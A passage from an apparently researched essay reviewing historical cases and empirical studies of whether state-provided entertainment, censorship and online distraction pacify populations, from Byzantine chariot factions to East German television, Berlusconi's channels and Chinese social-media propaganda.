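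One exchange between the Greens and the emperor Justinian's herald survives in a transcript. The Greens complained about a court official and about unpunished murders of their members. The herald called them Jews, Samaritans and Manichaeans and threatened to behead them, and the Greens eventually walked out. Cameron writes that emperors in Constantinople regularly met protests at the races with a contempt that would have outraged a crowd in Rome, and he denies that the factions were political at all. Feeney disagrees on the second point, arguing that a group that denounces an official to the emperor's face is acting politically whether or not it has an ideology. In 555 the Blues interrupted the city's anniversary games to protest about a bread shortage, which embarrassed Justinian in front of Persian ambassadors.

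The worst case came in January 532. Bury (1923) recounts it day by day in *History of the Later Roman Empire*. The city prefect had condemned seven rioters to death, but the hangman bungled two of the executions and the men, a Blue and a Green, fell to the ground alive. Monks carried them to a church, where soldiers guarded them. At the races three days later, both factions begged Justinian to spare the men, but he did not answer. During the twenty-second race the crowd began to shout "Long live the humane Greens and Blues!", which showed that the rivals had joined forces. Their watchword was *nika*, "conquer", which fans normally shouted at charioteers.

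That evening they broke open the prison and set fires that destroyed the entrance to the palace and the church of St Sophia. The next day the crowd demanded the removal of three ministers, and Justinian gave way. Bury thinks this would have satisfied the factions if they had been alone. But the city was full of country people ruined by taxes, and some senators wanted a different emperor. On Sunday the crowd crowned Hypatius, a frightened nephew of an earlier emperor, and sat him in the imperial box at the Hippodrome. Justinian was about to flee by ship when the empress Theodora talked him out of it. His generals then attacked the packed Hippodrome from two sides. Procopius, in *Justinian Suppresses the Nika Revolt, 532*, puts the dead at more than 30,000. That may be too high, since Bury doubts that Justinian had even 1,500 reliable soldiers.

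The races supplied a meeting place, leaders, practised chants and thousands of people used to acting together, which a revolt otherwise has to build from nothing. The senators' ambitions and the anger about taxes had other causes, and none of this made a revolt inevitable. The historian Greatrex stresses that the riot began routinely, with demands to release prisoners and dismiss officials. Most emperors handled such demands without a massacre, and he treats Justinian's own conduct as central to the explanation.

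The division between the factions could also help an emperor. According to Istanbul Tarihi's *The Nika Riot*, an emperor who backed one of the two large factions could count on an important part of the population, whereas Anastasius, who favoured the small Reds, had both large factions against him. During the revolt, Justinian sent the eunuch Narses into the city with a purse of gold to win back the Blues, and some of them deserted before the attack. Entertainment that splits people into rival groups may therefore protect a ruler better than entertainment that unites them, at least until the groups find a shared grievance.

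### Subsidised holidays in Nazi Germany

Unlike the Roman emperors, who inherited their games, the Nazi government built its leisure programme deliberately and quickly. In May 1933 it destroyed the trade unions and seized their property. It put workers into a German Labour Front, which could not strike or bargain over wages, and in November the Front founded a leisure organisation called Strength Through Joy, funded partly by union assets and members' dues. Strength Through Joy sold cheap theatre tickets, sports courses, hikes and package holidays, and its ships took some workers to Norway and Madeira. By 1939 Germans had taken tens of millions of its trips, although most were short outings and only a small minority of Germans went on a cruise.

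The motives are unusually well documented. Robert Ley, the head of the Labour Front, reported that Hitler wanted workers to have proper holidays because he needed a people with strong nerves for his larger political plans. The historian Shelley Baranowski explains in *Strength through Joy* (2004) that the government was holding down wages and consumer goods in order to rearm, and that subsidised leisure let it offer people a sense of rising living standards at a much lower cost than higher pay. The best-known product was the car later called the Volkswagen Beetle. More than 300,000 people paid for one in weekly instalments, and none had received it when war broke out.

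This fits the definition of pacification better than anything in Rome. Workers had lost their unions and their say over wages, and the state gave them holidays instead. The effect is harder to judge. Underground Social Democrats smuggled out reports describing some workers who disliked the regime but enjoyed the trips, and others who laughed at the whole programme. Police informers travelled with the tour groups, which suggests that the regime did not rely on the holidays to make people loyal. It was also sending union organisers and socialists to concentration camps, so fear alone might largely explain why workers stayed quiet.

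The cheap holidays did not keep workers entirely quiet. The British historian Tim Mason showed in *Social Policy in the Third Reich* that when rearmament made labour scarce, from about 1936, workers used their new bargaining power. They changed jobs for better pay, worked slowly and stayed away from work. The case is an imperfect guide to a future in which employers no longer need most people, because the holidays were meant to keep a workforce productive, and a population without work would have no labour to withhold.

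### Argentina's World Cup

The best detailed evidence of how spectacle and force combine comes from football. Argentina hosted the World Cup in 1978, about two years after a military coup. Salm (2018) writes in *Major sporting events versus human rights* that the coup had led to violent repression of the regime's critics. If spectacle replaced force, repression should have eased as the tournament approached and people turned to football.

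*International Sports Events and Repression in Autocracies* (Scharpf, Gläßel and Edwards, 2022) tested how the regime behaved, using detailed data on where and when its violence took place. The study found that the regime cleared the streets before the tournament, when its repression also became more covert, and then largely held back during the matches. This pattern was strongest around the hotels reserved for foreign journalists. During the tournament, the timing of attacks followed the journalists' working shifts, and afterwards violence rose again in the places where the foreign press had been.

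The hotel evidence makes the study much more convincing than a before-and-after comparison would be. A general change in the regime's attitude or its opponents' strength would not explain why repression varied with the location of press hotels and reporters' working hours. The study attributes the pattern to what Hertie School's *The repression behind international sporting events* calls a "scrutiny-publicity dilemma". A dictator wants the good publicity of a tournament but fears that foreign reporters will expose abuses or give dissidents an audience. Removing likely troublemakers in advance addresses both fears. A University of Copenhagen summary (2022) adds that tournaments in autocracies often set off this kind of repression.

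The World Cup therefore gave Argentina's regime a new reason to use force, and it used more. This result does not fully apply to games that a government provides for its own people, because the danger to the regime came from foreign reporters. Without visiting journalists, a state that streams entertainment into people's homes would have no comparable reason to clear the streets. The study also measured repression rather than public mood, so it does not show whether winning the World Cup made Argentines more content with the generals.

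### Saudi Arabia since 2016

Saudi Arabia is the clearest current case of a government making entertainment a national policy. In 2016, after a fall in oil prices, Mohammed bin Salman, who soon became crown prince, launched the Vision 2030 economic plan, and the king created a General Entertainment Authority. Concerts and festivals followed, and in 2018 cinemas reopened after more than 35 years. That year the Authority's head announced $64 billion of public and private investment over ten years. If the full sum arrived, it would be roughly $200 a year for each resident.

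The government's stated aims were mainly economic. Under Vision 2030, it planned to raise spending on culture and entertainment inside the country from 2.9 to 6 per cent of household spending, partly by attracting money that Saudis were spending in Dubai or Bahrain. It also promised jobs and a better quality of life. It did not list keeping people quiet among its aims, though few governments would state that publicly.

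The rest of the budget makes a political motive plausible. While the state was paying for concerts, it cut subsidies for fuel and electricity, introduced a 5 per cent sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020. In a 2017 paper for the think tank Chatham House, Jane Kinninmont described a change in the social contract. Saudis had accepted a lack of political rights in return for public jobs, subsidies and low taxes. The state now wanted to provide fewer of these benefits, and was offering more social freedom but no greater role in politics.

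The authorities made arrests throughout the opening. In September 2017 they detained prominent clerics and writers. In May 2018 they arrested women who had campaigned for the right to drive, a few weeks before the government granted it. In 2019 they detained a cleric, Omar al-Muqbil, after he criticised the Entertainment Authority. Madawi al-Rasheed, a Saudi anthropologist in exile, argues in *The Son King* (2020) that reform and repression were parts of a single project. In her account, the crown prince wanted Saudis to receive new freedoms as gifts from him rather than as something activists had won.

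That reading explains the arrest of the women drivers better than a theory of distraction does. Driving was a real demand, and the government met it while punishing the people who had made it. Many young Saudis had also wanted cinemas and concerts, so the new policy was partly a concession to them, though it gave some conservatives a new grievance. In June 2018 the king dismissed the head of the Authority after an online outcry over female performers in tight costumes at a Russian circus in Riyadh.

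The Saudi state has since moved into video games and international sport on a scale that no earlier government attempted. In 2022, a games company owned by its sovereign wealth fund announced a plan to invest about 38 billion dollars, and in 2025 the fund led an investor group that agreed to buy the American publisher Electronic Arts for 55 billion. The Journal of Politics blog's *What do dictatorships get from hosting sports events?* lists the 2034 men's World Cup in Saudi Arabia among the events autocracies are due to host. Most players of Electronic Arts games live in other countries, so these purchases look more like an attempt to gain profit and influence abroad than to keep Saudis occupied. But they also give a government that tolerates little criticism control over products that hold the attention of many millions of people.

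Saudi Arabia has seen no mass protest against the new taxes, and entertainment may have helped prevent it. But the share of Saudi women in the labour force has roughly doubled since 2017 and unemployment among citizens has fallen, which would improve the public mood even without state entertainment. Fear would also keep people from protesting, and surveys are of limited use for telling it from contentment in a country where people can be imprisoned for criticising the entertainment policy.

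## Natural experiments with entertainment television

Saudi Arabia opened its cinemas to the whole country at about the same time, so researchers can't compare Saudis who had cinemas with similar Saudis who didn't. For television, researchers have found natural experiments in East Germany, Italy and Indonesia, where some places had much poorer reception than others. The East German case comes closest to a direct test of whether entertainment pacifies people.

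### Dresden without West German television

By the 1980s, 85 to 90 per cent of people in communist East Germany regularly watched the two West German public channels, which were in German and more popular than East German television. The main exception was the Dresden district in the south-east, which East Germans called the "valley of the clueless". It was far from the western transmitters and partly behind hills.

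Most scholars assumed that these broadcasts had weakened the regime, since they showed how much better West Germans lived and reported on dissidents. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) tested that assumption with survey data that the East German state had kept secret. Between November 1988 and February 1989, a state institute for youth research questioned 3,564 people in Dresden and seven other districts. Most were teenagers or young adults, and the mean age was 23. Respondents filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and put them in a sealed urn. Some may still have hidden their opinions, but this would distort the comparison only if people in Dresden did so to a different extent than people elsewhere.

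Respondents rated three statements from 1 (fully disagree) to 4 (fully agree): that they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, that they felt closely attached to East Germany, and that those in power acted in line with the respondents' views.

### Dividing one gap by another

On all three statements, people who watched West German television gave almost the same answers as people who did not. The comparison is unreliable because viewers chose to watch. People who disliked the regime might have gone to more trouble to get a western signal, which would hide any calming effect.

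Kern and Hainmueller therefore used place of residence as an instrumental variable. This is something that changes whether people are exposed to a cause but has no other way of affecting the outcome. Living in Dresden changed people's viewing enormously:

| How often respondents watched West German television | Dresden district | Seven other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 5% | 65% |
| Several times a week | 9% | 26% |
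| Once a week | 2% | 2% |
| Less than once a week | 14% | 4% |
| Never | 64% | 2% |
| No answer | 6% | 1% |

Leaving out those who did not answer, 32 per cent of respondents in Dresden watched at least occasionally, against 98 per cent elsewhere. The gap in exposure was therefore 66 percentage points, or 0.66. In its simplest form, the instrumental-variable estimate is a ratio:

effect of watching = (average answer elsewhere − average answer in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

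For attachment to East Germany, the simple estimate was 0.22. This implies that answers outside Dresden were about 0.144 points higher on average, because the estimate is that gap divided by 0.66, the approximate share of people whose viewing depended on where they lived (Kern and Hainmueller put the share at 62 per cent). If television caused the whole gap, it must have moved those people by more than 0.144 points on average. The estimate applies only to them, and not to Dresden viewers who managed to watch anyway or people elsewhere who never wanted to.

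After adjusting for age, sex, parents' occupations and other characteristics, Kern and Hainmueller found that watching raised support for the regime by 0.19 to 0.26 points, equivalent to one viewer in every four or five moving up by one answer. They call this a rise of 11 to 15 per cent, apparently counting the lowest answer as zero. Relative to the average answers of 2.7 to 3.0, the rise is about 7 to 9 per cent.

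*How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023) re-examines 70 instrumental variable designs from leading political science journals and finds that at least 11 per cent relied on an instrument only weakly linked to the supposed cause. The Dresden study does not have this problem, since living in Dresden made a very large difference to viewing. It is harder to rule out that Dresden differed from the other districts in some other way that affected people's politics. Kern and Hainmueller compared the districts on 24 social and economic characteristics, such as pollution, housing and the number of doctors, and found no fundamental difference. In the fairly free elections of 1946, before television, Dresden had voted much like the other districts. Few people can have moved away for better reception, because East Germans moved to another county only about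 once in 64 years.

Even so, the main result depends on Dresden, a single district without a signal, and anything unusual about Dresden that wasn't measured would affect the estimate. The best answer to this worry comes from Greifswald, a town at the other end of the country that also had little western reception. Kern and Hainmueller replaced the Dresden group with 167 Greifswald respondents from a 1984 survey and again found that television raised support.

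### Escapism or deterrence

Television could have had this effect in two ways. The deterrence explanation is that West German programmes showed crime, drug abuse and mass unemployment, which made East Germans value what they had. The escapism explanation is that an evening of films and shows gave people relief from queues, shortages and political slogans, which made life more bearable and so made the regime more tolerable.

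If deterrence were the main cause, viewers should have felt less attached to West Germany. Kern and Hainmueller estimate that they did, by 0.17 to 0.19 points on a five-point scale, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. If escapism were the main cause, viewers should have been more satisfied with their options for spending free time. They were, by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This makes escapism the better explanation, though the test is indirect. Television raised both satisfaction with leisure and support for the regime, but the survey cannot show that the first caused the second.

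### Exit visas and satellite dishes

Answering a survey carried little risk, whereas an East German who applied to leave the country risked losing their job or facing prosecution. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per thousand residents, more than twice the average of the eight districts. East Berlin came second with 11.8 despite its excellent western reception, so television was not the only influence. A comparison within the Dresden district is more convincing. Between 1985 and 1988, counties there without western television averaged 6.0 applications per thousand residents a year, while those with full or partial reception averaged 2.8. The comparison covered only 16 counties, but the pattern was the same in all four years. An application to leave is also a demand on the state, so these figures measure pacification more directly than the survey does.

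East German officials eventually noticed the effect. In 1961 party youth squads had torn down hundreds of aerials that pointed west. By the mid-1980s the authorities had largely given up such efforts, and people in areas with poor reception were installing illegal satellite dishes. When officials ordered the removal of a dish in Marienberg that served 4,000 households, residents protested in large numbers. In Weissenberg, the mayor and local party officials pleaded to keep another dish, reporting that residents were "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave East Germany, though their wish to keep the dish gave them a reason to exaggerate. In August 1988 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, made private dishes almost entirely legal. It apparently also considered building relay stations to carry the western signal to Dresden.

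Here a government came to see the use of entertainment it had not planned, and stopped resisting it. The same files also suggest a less dramatic reading of the survey. People around Dresden were demanding television, which the state eventually conceded, while people elsewhere had no such grievance. Part of the difference in support may therefore be resentment in Dresden at missing something that nearly everyone else had. If so, entertainment would not necessarily make people drop demands about work or votes. The exit applications suggest that the effect went further, unless boredom was itself a reason to leave.

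### Better liked, and gone within a year

The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, nine months after the survey ended. This does not contradict Kern and Hainmueller's result, because they compared viewers with non-viewers at one point in time. Support could have been higher among viewers while falling in both groups, and other evidence suggests that it was falling. Friedrich, who ran the institute that carried out the survey, reported growing alienation among the young in a memo to a senior party leader, *Some Reflections on Mental and Cultural Processes in the GDR* (1988). The historian Wierling notes that, in internal polls, young people's identification with the state had peaked in the mid-1970s. Television may have slowed that decline a little.

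A revolution also does not need the majority to take part. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, a city of more than half a million where nearly everyone could watch West German television. A small rise in the average viewer's support for the regime is weak evidence of how the angriest tenth of the population felt. Many others may have hidden their views until protest looked safe. In the survey, about two thirds of respondents had agreed that those in power acted in line with their views. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* identifies mass demonstrations and mass flight to the West as the two key causes of the regime's fall. The flight began when Hungary opened its border, which was unrelated to what East Germans watched on television.

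If western entertainment had kept East Germans off the streets, counties with good reception should have had fewer protests in 1989. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) describes a later paper in which Kern matched counties without western television to similar counties with it and found no significant difference in how protest spread. *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television on protest* (Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, 2015) used more detailed data and also found that access to West German television did not affect the probability of protest. According to their summary in Good Authority, *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), they used police and secret-police records of 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990, estimated each county's signal from the terrain and the transmitters, and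 controlled for more than 20 county characteristics. The result was the same when they allowed television's effect to differ before and after the Wall fell.

Both papers tested the popular idea that western news helped protesters to coordinate, but their results count equally against the idea that television pacified people. The two effects may have cancelled out, with news bringing some people onto the streets and entertainment keeping others at home. To separate them, researchers need to vary access to news alone, as later experiments with Chinese censorship did. Comparing counties can also miss effects on the whole country, because someone who saw a march on television could phone a cousin who had no signal. Grdešić, in *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990*, followed events over time instead, and found that West German coverage of protests was associated with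 more protest in the first phase of the revolution. Paula, in *Repression Will Be Televised*, reports that western coverage of police violence encouraged protest across the country but discouraged it near where the violence happened.

Visits from West Germans seem to have had a clearer effect than television did. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make these visits easier, but travel restrictions remained tighter in some districts than in others. Stegmann (2018) found that the less restricted districts received more visitors and later saw more protest during the transition to democracy. Visits might have had a clearer effect than television because visitors brought news of western life without hours of entertainment every night.

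The additional loyalty among viewers does not seem to have outlived the regime. In *Media content's role in the making of a democrat*, Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2017) studied 426 towns and municipalities in Saxony, the state that includes Dresden, after reunification had given everyone the same channels. In 1990, turnout was 2.8 percentage points higher in places that had received western television under communism. Parties that Friehe and colleagues class as left-wing extremist, including the successor to the old ruling party, did about 1 point worse there. Right-wing extremist parties also did slightly worse in these places throughout the 1990s.

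The turnout gap shrank in later elections, and with a full set of controls it was no longer statistically significant. Friehe and colleagues probably overstate their certainty, because they treat hundreds of municipalities as separate cases although reception varied only between 13 counties. They attribute the gap to the West's free news coverage. Hartmann similarly found that access to western reporting on pollution made East Germans more likely to be active in environmental groups. West German television mixed news and entertainment, so none of these studies isolates the effect of entertainment.

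### Berlusconi's channels in Italy

Italy comes much closer to a test of entertainment alone. Until 1976 only the state broadcaster, RAI, could legally run television channels, and after that private channels could broadcast only locally. The businessman Silvio Berlusconi got round this by having local stations show the same programmes at the same time. By 1984 he had bought two rival networks, creating the group that later became Mediaset. In the mid-1980s, light entertainment took up 63 per cent of the group's airtime and films another 27 per cent, while RAI devoted more than half of its airtime to news and education. Mediaset had no news programmes until 1991.

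In 1985 Mediaset reached about half of all Italians with a good signal, and by 1990 it reached nearly everyone. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) asked whether places with an early signal voted differently after Berlusconi entered politics in 1994. Mediaset covered richer and larger towns first, so early reception was not random. To account for this, they calculated the signal each municipality received from the 1,710 transmitters and the signal it would have received if Italy had been flat. This let them compare nearby towns whose reception differed because a hill shielded one of them. As a check, they found that the signal did not predict votes for any of the main parties in elections from 1976 to 1992.

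In 1994, a signal stronger by one standard deviation (a typical difference between municipalities) gave Berlusconi's new party, Forza Italia, about 0.85 percentage points more of the vote. The result was almost the same in towns with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants, which no broadcaster would have chosen for their political value. The gain was modest compared with the party's 21 per cent of the national vote, but places with an early signal had on average only about three more years of Mediaset than the others, and the advantage lasted for five elections, until 2008.

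The effect differed greatly by age, which averages for whole towns don't show. The same difference in signal raised the probability of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 percentage points among people who were under 10 in 1985 and by 9.8 points among those who were 55 or over. There was no significant effect at the ages in between. Children and older people also watched the most television, so the effect seems to depend on how much people watch. This is relevant to people who lose their jobs, because they may start to watch as much as pensioners do.

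The two groups seem to have changed for different reasons. Older viewers became attached to the channels and kept watching when Mediaset introduced news programmes that favoured Berlusconi. A stronger early signal made them 17 points more likely to get their news mainly from Mediaset. Entertainment had given Berlusconi an audience of older viewers that he could later use as a politician, although he had not planned a political career when he built the network.

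Those who grew up with Mediaset were 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics as adults, and 10 percentage points less likely to belong to any association, such as a union, party or cooperative. In a 2012 test of adult skills, taken by only 4,598 Italians of all ages, they scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy, though the literacy result is statistically weak. Military records on 1.36 million conscripts show a much smaller effect, between 0.02 and 0.05 points on an intelligence scale from 1 to 7, so the damage to most children's abilities was probably slight.

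Forza Italia's advantage disappeared in 2013, when the Five Star Movement, a new populist party, first stood for parliament. It attacked the whole political class, including Berlusconi, and won a quarter of the vote. Its vote share was about half a percentage point higher in places that had received Mediaset early. This makes it unlikely that viewers had supported Berlusconi merely out of gratitude for his programmes. In surveys, these viewers were more likely to agree that politicians only want people's votes and that immigrants steal jobs, but no more likely to hold traditional conservative views on abortion or marriage. Durante and colleagues suggest that viewers who were less interested in politics responded to leaders who used simple language, as both Berlusconi and the Five Star leader Beppe Grillo did.

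Entertainment had not pacified these viewers to the point of staying at home on election day. Turnout in places with an early signal was no lower than elsewhere in any of the six elections from 1994 to 2013, and it was slightly higher in the last. Many of these viewers voted to remove the people in charge. However, interest in politics and membership of associations help people press a demand between elections. People who have less of both may be easier for a popular leader to mobilise, and less able to pursue a demand that no leader has taken up.

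### Fewer groups in Java, more freedom in India

Group membership matters for protest as well as for daily life. Many people blamed western radio for the rapid spread of East Germany's earlier uprising, in June 1953. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff found no evidence that broadcasts spread it, and think social ties probably did. If entertainment weakens such ties, it could make protest harder even for people who remain angry.

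In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009), the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java to test whether television and radio displace social activity. Because of the mountains there, some villages received more channels than others. With each additional channel, people spent about 15 minutes more a day on television and radio, and villages had about 7 per cent fewer active social groups, which is good evidence of displacement. People also reported trusting others less.

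But Olken found no sign that villages with more channels were worse at holding their leaders to account. Each village was building a road with public money, and Olken had engineers dig up samples of the finished roads to estimate how much the builders should have spent. Officials stole no more where reception was better, and discussions at village meetings were no worse. Perhaps a few active villagers were enough to monitor a road project. A national movement for higher benefits, which needs many thousands of members, might suffer more from the loss of local groups.

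Entertainment can also lead people to want more than they have. In *The Power of TV* (2009), the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed women in about 180 Indian villages between 2001 and 2003, while cable television arrived in 21 of the villages. Many of the most popular programmes were soap operas about city families, with female characters who had more education and freedom than most women in the villages. After cable arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. They also reported more say in household decisions and had fewer children.

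Cable operators chose which villages to connect, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison based on terrain, although Jensen and Oster checked that attitudes had not already been changing faster in the villages that later got cable. The women's new expectations concerned their own homes, and the study did not measure whether they also asked more of the government. But the programmes showed them lives with more choices than their own, and designers who wanted contented users could leave such lives out of a companion or game.

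## Censorship, distraction and shutdowns: field experiments and leaked records

West German television carried both news and entertainment, so the East German studies could not show whether viewers wanted the news or the entertainment. The internet also carries both, but it leaves a record of what each person opens. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) used such records to study what students in Beijing did when given a free way to bypass China's censorship.

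### Free access for students in Beijing

China's Great Firewall blocks foreign websites, including Google, YouTube and many western news sites. During the study, people could get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes traffic through a computer abroad. VPNs were free or cost up to 25 dollars a month, yet only about 3 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly bought one.

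In November 2015 Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates, most of them at one of China's top universities. They set aside 331 who already used a tool to bypass internet censorship and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups.

| Group | Students | Free access for 18 months | Encouragement for 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
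| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The encouragement consisted of newsletters about blocked websites for the first two months and four short quizzes over the next two. Students could find the quiz answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, and they earned $2.50 for each correct answer. Students in the encouragement-only group received the same material but could not open the sites, and their opinions hardly differed from those of the control group.

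Access alone changed very little. Only 55 per cent of the access-only group activated the tool, although setting it up took less than a minute. When Chen and Yang gave 100 students a free account with Youku, a Chinese video streaming service, 86 per cent activated it within a week. Students in the access-only group who used the tool actively spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They spent almost no time on foreign news sites, and fewer than 5 per cent visited one regularly. Some may have read about politics on Facebook or Twitter, but encryption hid the individual pages from the researchers.

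Fear of the authorities is an unlikely explanation. The students knew that the tool logged their activity, and most still used it to watch pornography at least once. They also seem to have answered political questions honestly. When asked directly, about 69 per cent said they did not completely trust the central government, and the share was almost the same when Chen and Yang used a method that concealed each person's answer.

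### What ten dollars of quizzes did

The quizzes changed what students read, but the newsletters had little effect. Among encouraged students who had activated the tool, reading of the *New York Times* rose to 5.6 minutes a week while the quizzes lasted, and it stayed up for the remaining year, after the payments had stopped. Averaged over everyone with free access, including those who never installed the tool, encouraged students read the paper for 3.4 minutes a week more than the others. By comparison, the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 13 minutes a week on its website. The students also read much more when there was news that Chinese outlets did not report. In the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about the hidden wealth of politicians and their families, their reading time was 157 per cent above its average.

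In April 2017, 1,372 of the original 1,807 students completed the final survey. Chen and Yang compared the students who had received both access and encouragement with those who had not been drawn to foreign news:

- On scales from 0 to 10, they rated the government's economic performance 1.25 points lower and its political performance 1.31 points lower. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower.
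- They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9 per cent that year, while the others expected 6.8 per cent.
- About 35 per cent planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, against 21 per cent of the others.
- When the free subscription ended, 23 per cent paid to renew it. Fewer than 1 per cent of students without earlier access bought one.

Across all outcomes combined, the median student in this group moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile of participants. That is a modest shift, but each student could earn at most ten dollars.

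The encouraged students were no more likely to report joining a protest or voting in local elections. They mostly planned to leave, like the East Germans around Dresden who applied for exit visas. Students at a top university can realistically hope to study abroad. Few people who had lost their jobs to machines would have that option, so the same disillusionment might lead them to protest or to do nothing.

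Chen and Yang think that demand for political news was low mainly because students underestimated how much foreign outlets would add to what they already knew. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang said in an article by the American Economic Association. In a simulation, giving every student free access raised the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers by only 3 percentage points. Access with encouragement brought the share to 98 per cent, partly because students told their roommates. The simulation assumes that the government would not react to a campaign on that scale, which is hard to believe.

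These results only partly support the claim that entertainment quiets people. Most students used their new freedom for things other than politics without any official steering them. But four small payments were enough to change their indifference, which would be surprising if years of online entertainment had destroyed their interest. The experiment does not show that entertainment caused the indifference, because it did not take entertainment away from any group. Years of censorship and official criticism of western media could also explain why students expected so little from foreign news.

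### Officials who change the subject

China's government also posts on social media under false pretences. Journalists and scholars long believed that it paid people half a yuan for each comment defending the party, which gave the writers the nickname "50-cent party". In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) tested this belief using two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. An anonymous blogger had leaked the emails in December 2014. In many of them, officials sent in copies of their posts to claim credit for the work.

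King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts from the emails. More than 200 government offices, including the tax and sports bureaus, had produced nearly all of them, and the researchers found no evidence in the emails that anyone was paid 50 cents a post. They sorted 200 randomly chosen posts by hand, then used software to estimate the share of each type in the whole collection. About 80 per cent cheered for China, its heroes or its future, and 14 per cent offered uncontroversial praise or suggestions. Almost none argued with critics of the government or taunted foreign countries.

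The posts came in bursts. During one, after riots in the Xinjiang region, the office reported creating hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and the "China Dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping.

One district might be unusual, so King and colleagues also searched 100 randomly chosen counties for similar accounts on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They selected accounts with ten or fewer followers that had reacted to the county government's posts. Cheerleading made up 64 per cent of these accounts' posts, and argument only 4 per cent. The team then wrote to a sample of the account holders, posing as ordinary admirers, and asked whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Of those who replied, 59 per cent said yes, compared with 57 per cent of known commenters in Zhanggong and 19 per cent of a comparison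 group of ordinary users.

The best-known result is the estimate that the government fabricates 448 million posts a year. King and colleagues reached it by scaling up from Zhanggong:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the emails during one year | Direct count | 30,215 |
| All such posts in Zhanggong | 30,215 × 1,031 suspected accounts ÷ 202 that appear in the emails | 154,216 |
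| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | 154,216 ÷ 290,000 users | 0.53 |
| Posts in Jiangxi province | 0.53 × 20.1 million users | 10.65 million |
| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | 10.65 million ÷ 14.7 million users | 0.73 |
| Posts in China | 0.73 × 618 million users | 448 million |

The calculation uses two different figures for the number of internet users in Jiangxi. Using either figure consistently would give a national total of about 328 million. The calculation also assumes that Zhanggong is typical of the country, so "hundreds of millions" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

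King and colleagues conclude that the government aims to distract people when they might otherwise gather and protest. The emails support this, since they include instructions for commenters to promote unity and guide opinion during "emergency events". But the largest burst, more than 18,000 posts about martyrs and veterans, came at a festival for honouring the dead, when officials might well have posted patriotic messages anyway. Positive posts are also the safest choice for an official who has to show finished work to a superior.

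King and colleagues could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone. They estimated that more than half appeared on government websites, where angry people probably spend little time. Even if the posts do distract people, they only have to do so until a crisis passes, whereas games or AI companions would have to pacify people for years.

Small distractions could still matter. Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, told Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, that most internet users are impatient. A government can therefore change what they read by making some information slightly easier to reach and other information slightly harder. Its own material doesn't have to be enjoyable if the alternative takes more effort.

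### Propaganda with generative AI

King and colleagues found that a person had written each of the Zhanggong posts, and generative AI can now do that work. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. Many had expected a flood of deepfakes (realistic but false recordings of candidates) but saw relatively few. Indian campaigners often used AI openly to promote their own side, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

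The interviewees found AI more useful for producing large amounts of material. It could translate a message into many languages, adapt it to narrow audiences and reword it so that hundreds of copies looked like independent opinions. Rewording would be especially useful to an office like Zhanggong's, because identical posts are easy to detect. Because the interviews cover only what people noticed in their work, they can't be used to measure how many voters changed their minds.

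Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025). After the site began using generative AI, it published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

Evidence from AI companies mostly concerns audiences abroad. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that produced comments in bulk for TikTok, X and other sites. In February 2026 it described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had documented a campaign to harass and silence critics overseas. Both operations attacked opponents much more than the Zhanggong officials did. These operations may have been unusual, or China's government may distract its own public but attack critics overseas. Neither case shows how Chinese officials use AI domestically.

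### China blocks Instagram

If entertainment keeps people quiet, taking it away should make them more demanding. Governments have occasionally created the conditions for testing this by accident. On 29 September 2014, three days after pro-democracy protests began in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people on the mainland used to share photographs. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used posts geotagged in mainland China to track what these users did next.

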